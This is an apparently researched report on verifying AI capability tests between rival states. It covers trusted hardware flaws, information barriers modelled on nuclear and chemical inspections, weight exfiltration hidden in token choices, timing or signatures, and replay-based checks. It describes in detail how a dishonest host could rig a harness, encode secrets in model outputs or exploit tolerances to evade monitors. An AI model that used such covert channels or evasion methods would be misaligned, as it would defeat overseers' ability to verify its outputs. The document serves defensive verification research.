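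The chipmakers did not promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* responds similarly to another attack by people with access to the motherboard. According to Wombatech (2025), Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, and none of the three companies makes the exclusion prominent.

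This position is defensible for products that mainly protect cloud customers from intruders and dishonest administrators, but it suits a treaty poorly because the most likely attacker is a government with the machine in its own building.

The companies sometimes repair flaws they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for an attack that needs physical access. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* describes an earlier attack, BadRAM, which used equipment costing less than $10 to fake AMD's attestation reports. TechRadar's *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed* reports that AMD issued new firmware. An attestation report can show whether a machine has certain fixes, so a monitor could reject a machine that lacks them. But a host that already had the signing key could forge that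 part of the report too.

Guarding the room would not stop every attack. Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware reported on in 2026, lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD machines and forge attestation reports without physical access. It worked every time in the researchers' tests. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a separate finding, that a host may be able to infer sensitive data from a protected program by observing how it uses shared parts of the processor. According to Intel, developers can prevent this by following its guidance when they write the program. Two states could require a small harness to follow that guidance, but compliance would be much harder to check in a large inference engine.

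Newer chips may be better, though the record so far is discouraging. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. They add that flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A test site would need only a small fraction of that number, so the parties could afford to replace its chips when researchers found a serious flaw.

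### Who holds the root key

Even an unbreakable TEE would depend on its maker, which uses a root key to vouch for the keys in individual chips. A government that obtained the root key, or ordered the maker to use it, could vouch for a key of its own and sign attestations on a machine with no TEE. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, and China's most likely alternative is Huawei.

| Host | Maker of the chips | What the monitor has to fear | What the host has to fear |
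|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American | A forged attestation made with the root key, or a physical attack | Mainly flaws in the chips that outsiders could exploit |
| China | American | A physical attack | Hidden features that leak weights |
| China | Chinese | A forged attestation made with the root key, or a physical attack | Mainly flaws in the chips that outsiders could exploit |

In the prototype, Amazon controlled both the TEE and the machines. This prevents a foreign host from tampering with the hardware, but requires it to send its model weights to an American company's data centre.

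Baker and colleagues discuss how two states could reduce their dependence on the chips' maker. They could transfer the authority to sign firmware from the maker to parties they had agreed on. They could also take apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, and scan them with electron microscopes to see whether they matched the published design. This process destroys the chips, and modern ones can have about a hundred layers. The maker would also have to disclose a valuable design, and experts would still have to search that design for backdoors. Firmware needs a separate physical check, because malicious firmware can report a false hash of itself, much as Thompson's compiler concealed its own backdoor.

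### Jointly secured clusters

The parties could instead run the test on computers that both of them guard. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the monitor supplies, secures and operates the chips. The host controls what they call the outer room, and its staff supervise the operators, block radio signals and unauthorised cables, and search people on their way out. The monitor can trust the result because it controlled the machines, and the host relies on strict limits on what may leave the room, so neither has to trust a key hidden in a chip.

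The cluster could be much smaller than the thousands of accelerators a company may use to serve its customers. A server with eight recent accelerators has enough memory for the hypothetical one-terabyte model. The host could keep or destroy any part that had held the weights.

Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and the choice of chips shows why. If China were the monitor, it would probably want to supply Chinese accelerators to test an American model that runs on Nvidia chips. The American developer would have to adapt its inference engine to them, and a careless or deliberately poor adaptation could make the model slower or less capable. If China accepted American accelerators, it would again depend on the host's companies, although it could buy the chips through several dealers and choose at random which ones to use.

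The cluster also does not show whether the host brought the right model. The monitor would need evidence linking the tested weights to those in use elsewhere, such as a hash of the weights or a replay of some of the deployed model's replies.

### Monitoring the host's machines from outside

The host could also keep its own accelerators and let the monitor attach separate devices to them. Both sides would examine the devices, which could be much simpler than an AI chip. Baker and colleagues consider two types, network taps and analog sensors.

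A network tap copies some of the data passing between servers, so that trusted computers can compare it with what the host claims to be running. At 100 gigabytes a second, the data would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so the tap could keep only random samples. Tapping the faster links between individual chips would require changes to proprietary hardware. Confidential computing may also encrypt the traffic, in which case the host would have to share the keys with vetted equipment or turn the encryption off.

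Analog sensors measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. They may reveal that the accelerators are doing a lot of undeclared work, which could slow the tested model and cause timeouts. They would not detect a scorer that recorded ten successes as failures, since falsifying those results takes almost no computing power.

Scher and Thiergart describe a more ambitious device, a secure processor beside each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

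### Using several makes of TEE

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure on TEEs from different makers and letting each party choose which attestation to believe. The monitor could go further and accept a result only if all the attested scores agreed, within the range expected from chance. The host would then have to break a TEE from every maker to forge a result. But all the machines would hold the same secrets, so breaking any one would expose the secrets.

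Suppose a test runs on one American and one Chinese machine, and the host has an independent 10% chance of breaking each. To forge both attestations, the host must break both machines, so its chance falls from 10% with a single machine to 1%. To read the monitor's tasks, it needs to break only one, so its chance rises from 10% to 19%. With three machines of different makes, the figures would be 0.1% and about 27%. The host has a similar worry about its weights, because a hidden feature in any of the machines might leak them.

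A jointly secured room would ease this trade-off. The host's control of the exits would protect its weights even if one of the machines had a hidden feature, and the monitor's guards would make it harder for the host to attack the machines and read the tasks. The parties could then use two makes of machine to strengthen the result with less risk to their secrets, but they would have to pay for both sets and adapt the model to run on each.

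## Limiting what leaves the test site with information barriers

Guards can stop people from carrying disks out of a jointly secured room, but the test result has to leave, and someone could rig the testing tool to hide secrets in that result. An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that releases only the agreed result of a measurement. Nuclear laboratories have built prototypes since the 1990s, and chemical weapons inspectors have a version that is mostly software.

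### Measuring a warhead without seeing the data

Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons that reveal its amount and type, and a full record of them could help someone work out a warhead's design. In a nuclear information barrier, a sealed processor compares the readings with agreed thresholds and shows the inspectors only a green or red light.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. Their instrument, AVNG, was meant to check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons grade, and whether its mass exceeded a threshold. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design. The computers had no hard drives and stored secret readings only in memory that goes blank without power. If anybody opened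 the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate device called the security watchdog would cut the power, erasing the readings.

Progress towards an instrument that both sides accepted was slow. Los Alamos demonstrated the first American prototype in 1999, but nobody certified or authenticated it (White 2012, *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*). In August 2000, the American side showed a Russian delegation another system, which tested a real nuclear weapon component for six properties in about an hour. The American side certified this system for use at the site and documented it as if Russia were going to authenticate it.

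Russia built AVNG with American funding, certified it for use at a Russian facility and demonstrated it in the closed city of Sarov in June 2009. The American observers had to stay in a conference room outside the secure area, where they followed the measurements by telephone and later watched them on video. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to smile and wave at particular moments, and each morning they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear in it. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, concludes that many such layers can increase confidence but will generally not make it absolute.

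Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007, partly to find out whether a state without nuclear weapons could help to verify disarmament. Each built a copy of a jointly designed information barrier and tested it in a June 2009 exercise, with radioactive cobalt in place of a warhead. *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010) reports that the barrier deleted its data as soon as it had shown a green or red light. The exercise did not include authenticating the equipment, which the host supplied.

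The two countries later tested the barrier on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and then changed it to make the results more accurate. They also wrote its software in two programming languages to compare how easily inspectors could authenticate each version. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still calls the barrier a research tool. It worked in the laboratory, but the project had yet to settle how inspectors should interpret the barrier's light when they don't know what is in the container.

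### Old and simple processors

An American system built between 2005 and 2008 used commercial products wherever possible, including a version of Windows XP. White notes that this made it easier to build but harder to authenticate.

Moritz Kütt, Malte Göttsche and Alexander Glaser argue in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* that inspectors could authenticate equipment more easily if it used common, thoroughly tested hardware and software instead of a unique design each time. *Information barrier experimental* adds that the builders of earlier prototypes typically did not publish their designs in detail. The first barrier from this work used the Red Pitaya, a small commercial measurement board, and compared an item's gamma rays with a stored template from a trusted item. The Princeton Program on Science and Global Security's *Can one dismantle a nuclear weapon without learning anything about its design?*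 describes the second, which used the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, in an Apple II computer. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, and its designers are very unlikely to have planned a backdoor for warhead inspections decades later. The prototype detected subtle differences in radiation within two to three minutes.

These experiments showed that a barrier can be cheap, open and very simple. They did not solve the problem of the template, which is secret and only useful if it came from a genuine warhead. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) demonstrates a complete measurement chain with no processor or other programmable parts.

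A large AI model could not run on a 1970s processor, but the parties could still pass its test results through a simple device before they leave the site. In the American system of 2005–2008, Windows ran the measurement and a single 8-bit chip did the final processing. For an AI test, a similar chip could accept a number between 0 and 400 and reject everything else, however complicated the machines behind it were. This would help the host much more than the monitor. Both could examine the chip that limits leaks, but it would pass on a false score as readily as a true one, so the correctness of the score would still depend on everything behind the chip.

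### A restricted mode for chemical inspections

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already uses this kind of barrier. Its inspectors can analyse samples on site with an instrument that separates the chemicals and identifies each one by the masses of its fragments. The full result could expose a factory's trade secrets, so the software has a restricted mode, often called blinded mode, that compares the sample with an approved library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and displays only the matches.

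The restricted mode shows that a barrier can work on standard equipment during real inspections, but it also makes errors harder to resolve. A harmless substance may resemble a listed one, and inspectors who cannot see the complete data may be unable to rule out a false match. The restricted mode also will not report a dangerous chemical that is missing from the library. Similarly, a scorer that reports only agreed categories of behaviour would miss dangerous behaviour that nobody had listed.

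### Building a barrier for an AI test

A barrier for the invented test of 400 tasks could have five parts:

1. **No network.** The machines that hold the model, the tasks and the harness connect only to one another. The exit chip sends data out through a link that physically cannot carry anything back.
2. **A fixed output format.** The chip releases one whole number, always in the same form, with no comments, file names or optional fields.
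3. **Fixed timing.** The result appears at an agreed hour, even if the test finished a day earlier.
4. **Host review before release.** The host checks that the message has the agreed form before the monitor receives it.
5. **Wiped memory.** The machines keep secrets only in memory that needs power, and the parties switch them off together at the end.

The timing of a result can also reveal information. Tolk warns that a short measurement could tell inspectors that a radiation source is strong, and an AI test that finishes early would be similarly revealing. A harness designed to leak information could also encode a message in the time at which it releases the result.

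A digital signature could carry hidden data out of the test site even when the output has a fixed format. A typical signature is 512 bits long, and many signing methods use a random number, which a dishonest signer can choose so that the signature contains hidden data. The parties could use a method that allows only one valid signature for each message, or their delegations could sign the output after it has left the barrier.

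Britain and Norway practised host review in their 2009 exercise. The inspectors wrote on numbered notepads that the host supplied, and the host read their notes before the inspectors left the secure area. The two sides held the measurement data jointly until the host released it. In an AI test, however, a host that sees the score first might withhold a bad one. The agreement should allow the host to object only to the form of the message, and treat an unreleased result as a failed inspection.

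If a faulty door switch cuts the power near the end of a two-day AI test, the memory is wiped and the parties have to start again. This is much less of a problem with an instrument that takes an hour. The agreement would have to limit such restarts, in case the host caused them on purpose.

### Measuring the leak in bits

If a barrier can produce N different outputs and the monitor observes nothing else, each output can carry at most

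log₂ N bits

The number of possible outputs limits how much information the barrier's output can carry, even if the entire tool is malicious. A verdict of "complies" or "does not comply" has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. A score from 0 to 400 has 401 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 401, or just under 8.7 bits. If the barrier reports a pass or fail for each of the 400 tasks, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible combinations, so the limit is 400 bits.

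Full transcripts can carry far more information. If each of 400 tasks produces 50,000 tokens, the transcripts contain 20 million tokens. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so the transcripts can carry about 332 million bits, or 42 megabytes.

| What leaves the site | Maximum leak | What the monitor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1 bit | Almost nothing |
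| Score from 0 to 400 | 8.7 bits | An implausible total |
| Pass or fail for each task | 400 bits | A strange pattern, such as failures on the easiest tasks |
| Full transcripts | 42 megabytes | False timeouts, parsing errors and signs that the model held back |

Even the transcripts could hold only about 0.004% of the one-terabyte model, so a thief would need roughly 24,000 complete tests to copy out all the weights.

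The same calculation shows that the timing of a score's release can carry more information than the score itself. If a harness could release its score at any second within an hour, the timing could carry log₂ 3,600, or 11.8 bits. By contrast, allowing the barrier to show one of 16 error codes in place of a score would raise the limit by less than 0.1 bit.

### Why a small leak can still matter

Weights are unusually large secrets, but a key that protects encrypted files is often only 256 bits long, so a list of 400 passes and fails could hold one. If the model solves 90 of the 400 tasks, there are about 2³⁰³ ways to choose which 90 to mark as solved, so the harness could report the correct score and still hide a complete key in the list. Even if each report contained only the score, about 30 reports could together hold the key, so the host would have to limit the number of tests as well as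 the size of each report.

Training methods also take little space to describe. A useful idea for training a better model might fit on one page of about 3,000 characters, and 42 megabytes is enough for 14,000 such pages. The model might even explain the idea in plain language while reasoning about a task. The limit in bits doesn't measure how valuable the information is. The host should therefore keep keys and training records off the test machines altogether, so that no tool there can leak them.

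### Weights hidden in ordinary replies

If the monitor insists on seeing transcripts, the host needs to know whether they contain hidden data. Language models often have several reasonable choices for the next token, and an attacker who controls the choice can use one token to represent 0 and another to represent 1. The text still reads normally, but an accomplice can recover the hidden data.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied this attack on AI companies' servers. In their defence, a separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of the replies and looks for tokens that an honest run of the model was unlikely to produce. Small numerical differences between machines cause some mismatches even in honest replies, so an attacker can still hide data among them. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters,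 the defence cut the amount of data an attacker could send by more than 99.5%. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

The defence assumes that the attacker has no other channel, such as timing, and cannot predict which replies the trusted server will check. It also assumes that the checking software and the logs are sound. These are strong assumptions, but a treaty host might find them easier to meet than a company serving millions of users, because it would have only 20 million tokens to examine and could check all of them before releasing any. Checking is also faster than generating the replies, typically three to ten times as fast according to Rinberg and colleagues, because the model can process a whole text at once.

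But the defence is designed to protect weights, and 0.5% of 42 megabytes is still about 200 kilobytes. In a follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) confirm that small secrets remain exposed. Their method, which adds up weak evidence from many replies, detected every simulated attack by someone who did not know the random seed, usually within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. They also tested the earlier rule from Rinberg and colleagues, setting it to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It missed these attacks and gave false alarms on every honest series of replies. However, Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so this is a test of one way of using their rule.

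An attacker who knew the seed did much better. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the new method failed to detect a leak of 0.03 bits per token in 250 replies. Those replies would contain roughly 70,000 tokens, so the attacker could have sent about 2,100 bits, enough for eight encryption keys. At that rate, leaking one terabyte would take more than 200 trillion tokens.

The parties would therefore have to keep their jointly chosen random seed from any part of the tool that could use it to hide data. A small separate device could combine their two secret numbers into the seed and choose the tokens, so that neither the harness nor the inference engine had access to the seed.

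### What the monitor can no longer see

Every restriction that protects the host also makes it harder for the monitor to notice a skewed test. A monitor with full transcripts could find the ten false timeouts in the invented example. One that receives only a score of 78 has no reason to suspect a problem, and one that receives only "complies" can't see that the score was close to the limit.

Information barriers also make accidental faults harder to find. In the first two American prototypes, some intermittent faults appeared only in secure mode, when diagnostic information was unavailable. Langner and colleagues report that the engineers spent much time looking for the causes, and suggest showing error codes to the host alone. That would help with repairs but would leave the monitor dependent on the host's account of what went wrong. A short list of error codes would add little to what could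 leak, so an AI barrier could show the same code to both sides.

A helpful host can make this problem harder to notice. The UK-Norway Initiative's 2015 paper distinguishes trust in the other side from confidence in one's own ability to detect cheating, and warns that inspectors who get to know their hosts may confuse the two. A monitor who has spent a week with friendly engineers and seen a green light may feel more certain than the evidence justifies.

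### Trials on known models

AVNG had an open mode in which observers could see the full data from materials that were not secret. One computer made the measurements, while a second had information on whether the item was secret and controlled what the observers could see. Data could pass only from the first computer to the second, so the measuring computer could not directly detect which mode was in use. During the demonstration, the American observers chose which reference material the operators would measure next.

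An AI test could use the same arrangement. The parties would first run a model that both possess, with every transcript visible, and then run the host's model with only the score visible. The harness would receive no signal that the mode had changed. However, a rigged harness might identify the host's model from its replies, much as a rigged detector might identify a warhead from its radiation. The parties could make this harder by training several known models to write like the host's model and running them in an order that the monitor chooses.

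The parties would also have to run each known model more than once, because random variation in a single trial could hide the loss of ten successes. With a standard deviation of eight tasks per trial, the average of six trials would have a standard error of about 3.3 tasks, so a loss of ten would be noticeable.

### Sealed logs

The parties could also keep the transcripts without letting either side read them alone. The harness would encrypt each transcript separately before the machines lost power, and opening one would require a key from each state. The disks would stay in the host's country, in a container sealed by both states. The monitor would take home only a hash of the complete log, so the host could not replace a transcript later without being detected. The hash would have to come from the exit chip or another trusted device, because a harness that had been tampered with could output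 hidden data instead.

If the parties opened the logs only in a dispute, a monitor that saw only a plausible score might never have grounds to start one. It would be better to let the monitor open a small random sample after every test. If ten of the 400 transcripts contained false timeouts, the chance of finding at least one of them would be 23% with a sample of ten, 74% with a sample of 50, and about 95% with a sample of 100.

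A hundred transcripts could carry up to about 10 megabytes, so the host would probably want the inspectors to read them in its building and leave without copies. OpenAI accepted a similar compromise with METR's investigators. An inspector could still memorise a training method, which the host could not make secret again. The host's staff would also learn the monitor's tasks if they read the same transcripts, though the monitor could stop using those tasks afterwards.

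## Replaying model inference to check a result

Inspectors can use replay to check whether the declared model wrote the replies in a sealed transcript. The transcript alone can't show this, because the host might have loaded a weaker model or edited the replies before the harness recorded them. In a replay, the parties load the declared weights on a machine they both trust, feed in the recorded inputs and see whether the model gives the recorded replies again. The comparison is simplest if the same computation always gives the same result, but with language models it usually doesn't.

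### Why the same prompt gives different replies

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The inference engine then picks the next token partly at random, favoring high scores. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, when the engine always takes the token with the highest score, the same input can produce different outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave the open model Qwen-3-235B the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero in 2025 and got 80 different outputs.

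The differences come from rounding. Computers usually store the numbers in a model in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to −100 million gives −100 million again. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of addition:

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 0

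Every logit depends on many sums with thousands of terms, and the order of addition in them depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests that a server processes together. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A GPU spreads its work over many small processing units. When a batch is too small to keep them all busy, the software may split each long sum into parts, give the parts to different units and add up the partial results. The new grouping can change the last digits. On a public service, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests.

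Small rounding differences affect the reply only when two tokens have almost the same score. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched runs of five open models with a repeatable reference run and found that the chosen token changed in 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. The rounding differences did not build up before the first changed token, and after it the model was continuing a different text.

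In the invented example, each of the 400 attempts is about 50,000 tokens long. At the rates Chu and colleagues measured, a rerun would diverge from the original after roughly 80 to 330 tokens on average. A monitor that only reran the test and compared the texts would find a mismatch in practically every attempt, even if the host was honest.

### Making inference repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy was a set of batch-invariant kernels, GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Two widely used open inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on this idea. The kernels are slower because they give up optimizations for particular batch sizes. Gond and colleagues found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication, the most time-consuming operation, was 63% slower than the standard version. In another test, they switched on SGLang's deterministic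 mode for one of the 11 requests it was serving. The speed of the whole batch fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415.

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates tokens in the usual fast way and then recomputes the latest few dozen in a batch of fixed shape, which fixes the order of addition. It releases the tokens that match. If one doesn't, the system goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests in their tests needed no correction. MarginGate rechecks less, because it recomputes a step only when the two highest scores are closer than a threshold, which its developers set by trial for each model.

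Neither method has a proof that covers the whole engine. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines what such a proof would have to show. For a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same random state must produce bit-for-bit identical logits at every position that both reach. This must hold regardless of which other requests share the batch, how the engine splits a long prompt, or whether it reuses stored results from an earlier request.

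Qin and colleagues tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang. By this standard, three of the four matched in every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some comparisons of every kind on Gemma 3 4B. One cause of the failures was an attention program that chose its method based on the longest text in the batch, so one long request could change the results of the others.

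Their own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It also has a machine-checked proof of about 65,000 lines for its 14,000 lines of code. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly.

| Method | How it works | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | One order of addition for all batch sizes | Identical bits in many tests, but not for every model | Over half the speed in one test of SGLang |
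| LLM-42 | Recomputes recent tokens in a fixed shape and corrects mismatches | Identical tokens, if the recomputation is repeatable | Grows with the share of requests that need repeatable output |
| MarginGate | Recomputes only near ties | Identical replies in tests, with a threshold set for each model | Recomputes 15% to 50% of steps; about half the added delay of LLM-42 on two models |
| Vosti | Fixed kernels and a machine-checked proof | Identical bits, if the compiler and GPU work correctly | Generates faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes, slower than SGLang's deterministic ones |

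Vosti's guarantee is the most attractive for a treaty test, but Vosti runs on a single GPU and was tested only on models of up to 31 billion parameters. The invented model has a trillion parameters and needs several GPUs, which would also have to add up their partial results in a fixed order. LLM-42 saves money by making only some requests repeatable, which is little help to parties that need every request to be repeatable.

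The parties have an easier option than a commercial service because no outside users share their machines. They could run the attempts one at a time. At 50 tokens per second, the 20 million tokens in the invented test would take about four and a half days. They might also use a constant batch size, padded with dummy requests, since Gond and colleagues observe that most kernels process all batches of the same shape in the same way.

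The rerun would then have to follow the same procedure as the original. Feeding in a finished reply all at once is faster than generating it again, but it changes the dimensions of the matrix operations, which can change the results. In one of the SGLang configurations that Qin and colleagues tested on Llama, the two methods gave identical logits in only 3 of 384 comparisons.

### The replay protocol

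*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial version of replay from Eigen Labs, a blockchain company. Each request fixes the software container, GPU type, driver version, sampling settings and random seed. The operator signs hashes of the request and the reply and publishes an encrypted copy of both. If anyone challenges the result within a set period, a committee reruns the request inside trusted execution environments and votes on whether the bytes match. The operator loses a deposit if the committee finds a mismatch.

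Two states would have no deposit to seize, and they would probably not want to wait for a challenge. Their version could go as follows:

1. Before the test, both states sign the hashes of the weights, inference engine, driver and settings, specify the type of chip, and choose the random seed together.
2. During the test, the harness records every input to the model and every reply, in order.
3. Afterwards, the host combines the hashes of all the records into a single hash, as a transparency log does, and gives it to the monitor.
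4. The two states jointly draw random numbers that select which replies to check.
5. Trusted hardware, such as a jointly guarded cluster, checks the selected records and the weights against their hashes and reruns those replies.
6. The hardware compares the results bit by bit and reports how many replies matched.

The host has to commit to its records before replies are drawn for replay. If it knew the selection in advance, it could compute those replies honestly and alter the rest. The final report is a single number, so the monitor can learn whether the records are genuine without reading them. According to Baker and colleagues, one remaining task is to build small clusters that both sides can secure.

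If the host altered a share f of the replies, the chance that n random samples include at least one altered reply is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the replies are altered (f = 1%) and the sample contains 300 replies (n = 300), the chance of missing every altered reply is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. The formula does not depend on the size of the test, so 300 samples work as well for a million replies as for ten thousand.

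But a careful cheat would alter far fewer than 1% of the replies. If each attempt in the invented test consists of 50 replies, the test has 20,000. To hide ten successful attempts, the host might need to change only the one reply in each that contains the secret phrase, or 0.05% of all replies. Rerunning a sample of 300 would catch at least one of these ten only about 14% of the time. For a 95% chance, the parties would have to rerun about 5,200 replies, roughly a quarter of the test.

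The parties might as well rerun the whole test rather than a sample of it. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so repeating 20 million tokens would be cheap compared with guarding the building. Sampling is more useful after a model's release, when it may be writing billions of replies.

### When the hardware differs

The outputs of two runs will generally match bit for bit only if both use the same type of chip and the same software. The parties may be unable to meet these conditions, because a Chinese monitor might refuse to rely on Nvidia's chips for the rerun, or the host's newest accelerators might be unavailable for the trusted cluster. The outputs will then differ slightly even if nobody has cheated, so the parties need a way to distinguish rounding differences from tampering.

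Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference", to do this. It makes use of the way many inference engines sample. For every token i in the vocabulary, the engine takes the logit ℓᵢ and adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

It then picks the token with the largest z. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with the probability the model assigns to it. Anyone who knows the seed can calculate the random numbers, so only the logits can change the choice.

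The checker feeds the recorded text into its own copy of the model, calculates its own logits and adds the same random numbers. Say that a is the token with the largest z in the checker's calculation and b is the token in the record. The score for that position is

δ = z_a − z_b

If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. If they differ only because rounding tipped a near tie, δ is small. For example, suppose the checker gets 12.40 for "cat", 12.38 for "ls" and 7.10 for "exit". If the recorded token is "ls", δ is 0.02, which rounding could explain, but if it is "exit", δ is 5.30, which rounding could not explain. The checker caps very large values of δ, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs. Because the checker always continues from the recorded text, one mismatch does not affect the values for later tokens.

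Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models using Nvidia's A100 and newer H200 GPUs. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share of tokens matching the reference varied with the setup.

| Setup being checked | Matching tokens |
|---|---|
| Same GPU type and engine as the checker (H200) | Nearly 100% |
| Four H200s sharing the work | 98% |
| One A100 | 97% |
| H200 with a different inference engine | 95% |
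| H200 with the stored context compressed to 8 bits | 96% |
| H200 with the weights compressed to 4 bits | 93% |
| H200 with the wrong seed | 85% |

The scores separate these cases better than the match rates do, because they also measure how far each mismatch is from a tie. A 300-token batch from the model with 4-bit weights scored higher than an honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. Keeping false alarms below 1% took around 1,000 tokens. This method would almost certainly expose a host that weakened its model throughout a test of 20 million tokens.

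Smaller changes were harder to detect across GPU types. When the honest baseline included both A100s and H200s, Token-DiFR's standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. When both sides used the same H200 setup, a few thousand tokens were enough. In the table, the honest run on a different engine matched less often than the run with a compressed context. Karvonen and colleagues left the different engine out of their main baseline and conclude that users must decide which differences to accept. Two states would have to negotiate that, and a host planning to cheat would ask for a wide tolerance. The A100 results may not carry over to chips from other makers, whose arithmetic may differ more.

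A tolerance also gives the host some choice over the text. If rounding alone can change 1% of tokens, an attempt of 50,000 tokens contains about 500 places where the host might choose either of two tokens without raising suspicion. It could try different choices until the model failed the task, and each token would still look like the result of ordinary rounding. Exact replay prevents this, which is a good reason to insist on identical chips where possible.

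The host could provide more evidence by recording a compressed summary of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues used such summaries to detect 4-bit weights from just two tokens. But a host could write any text it liked, then run the model over it and record genuine summaries. The summaries would therefore have to supplement the token scores.

Replay can also reveal innocent mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public. Two of those with high scores were using an older chat template, which probably explained much of the difference. They also describe a fault at Anthropic that kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. A fault like that would make a model fail tasks it could otherwise do, and both sides would want to know.

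### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could make the rerun unnecessary. The host would run the model and produce a proof that the reply came from weights with a certain hash. The monitor could check the proof on its own computer, without seeing the weights or trusting the host's chips.

The difficulty is the time it takes to produce the proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system called zkLLM, which needed 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. They also cite an estimate that a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to prepare and 18 to prove. That estimate assumes a separate pass for every token, but a prover might be able to cover a finished reply in a single pass. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) say in *TensorCommitments* that such proofs take minutes per query. Even at 803 seconds per reply,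 proving the 20,000 replies in the invented test would take one machine six months, and the invented model is nearly 80 times as large as the one zkLLM ran.

Baser and colleagues propose a method that takes less computation. The host commits to the model's internal values as it runs, and the monitor asks for proofs about selected layers. In their tests on LLaMA2, this added less than 1% to the host's computing time. Because the monitor checks only some layers, it gets a statistical guarantee instead of a complete proof. The method also needs a trusted party to generate its public parameters from a secret and keep that secret hidden, because anyone who knew it could forge proofs. Rival states would have to generate the parameters jointly so that neither learned the whole secret.

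For now, rerunning the model in a guarded room looks far more practical than using proofs. If proofs took thousands of times less computation, they would be most valuable to a host that did not want its weights to leave its own machines.

### Replaying tests that use tools

In an intrusion test, the model's next command depends on what the practice server returned after the previous one. The server's output may include the time of day, process numbers or the order in which two programs happened to finish, so a second run would soon take a different course. The harness therefore has to record every output that goes back to the model. In the rerun, the checker supplies the recorded outputs instead of running the server. The EigenAI design binds any documents or tool outputs to the request by including a combined hash of them.

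A successful rerun shows that the model would have written those commands after seeing those outputs, but not that the outputs were genuine. A host could alter the practice server so that a correct attack returned "connection refused", and the model's replies to that false error would still match bit for bit. To detect this, the parties could run the recorded commands on a clean copy of the server and compare the outputs, ignoring agreed differences such as the time. They could reduce those differences by giving the server a fixed clock and restoring it from the same snapshot for each attempt.

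Timeouts need a separate check because replay doesn't reveal whether a transcript was cut short. If the host cut off ten transcripts just before the model found the secret phrase, every remaining token would still match. Limiting each attempt by tokens rather than minutes would let the parties catch this by counting the tokens. An attempt should end only when the model stops or reaches the limit, and a transcript that ends earlier is evidence of a fault or tampering.

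If a testing agent or an AI scorer took part, the parties could replay its inference in the same way, using its own weights, seed and recorded inputs.

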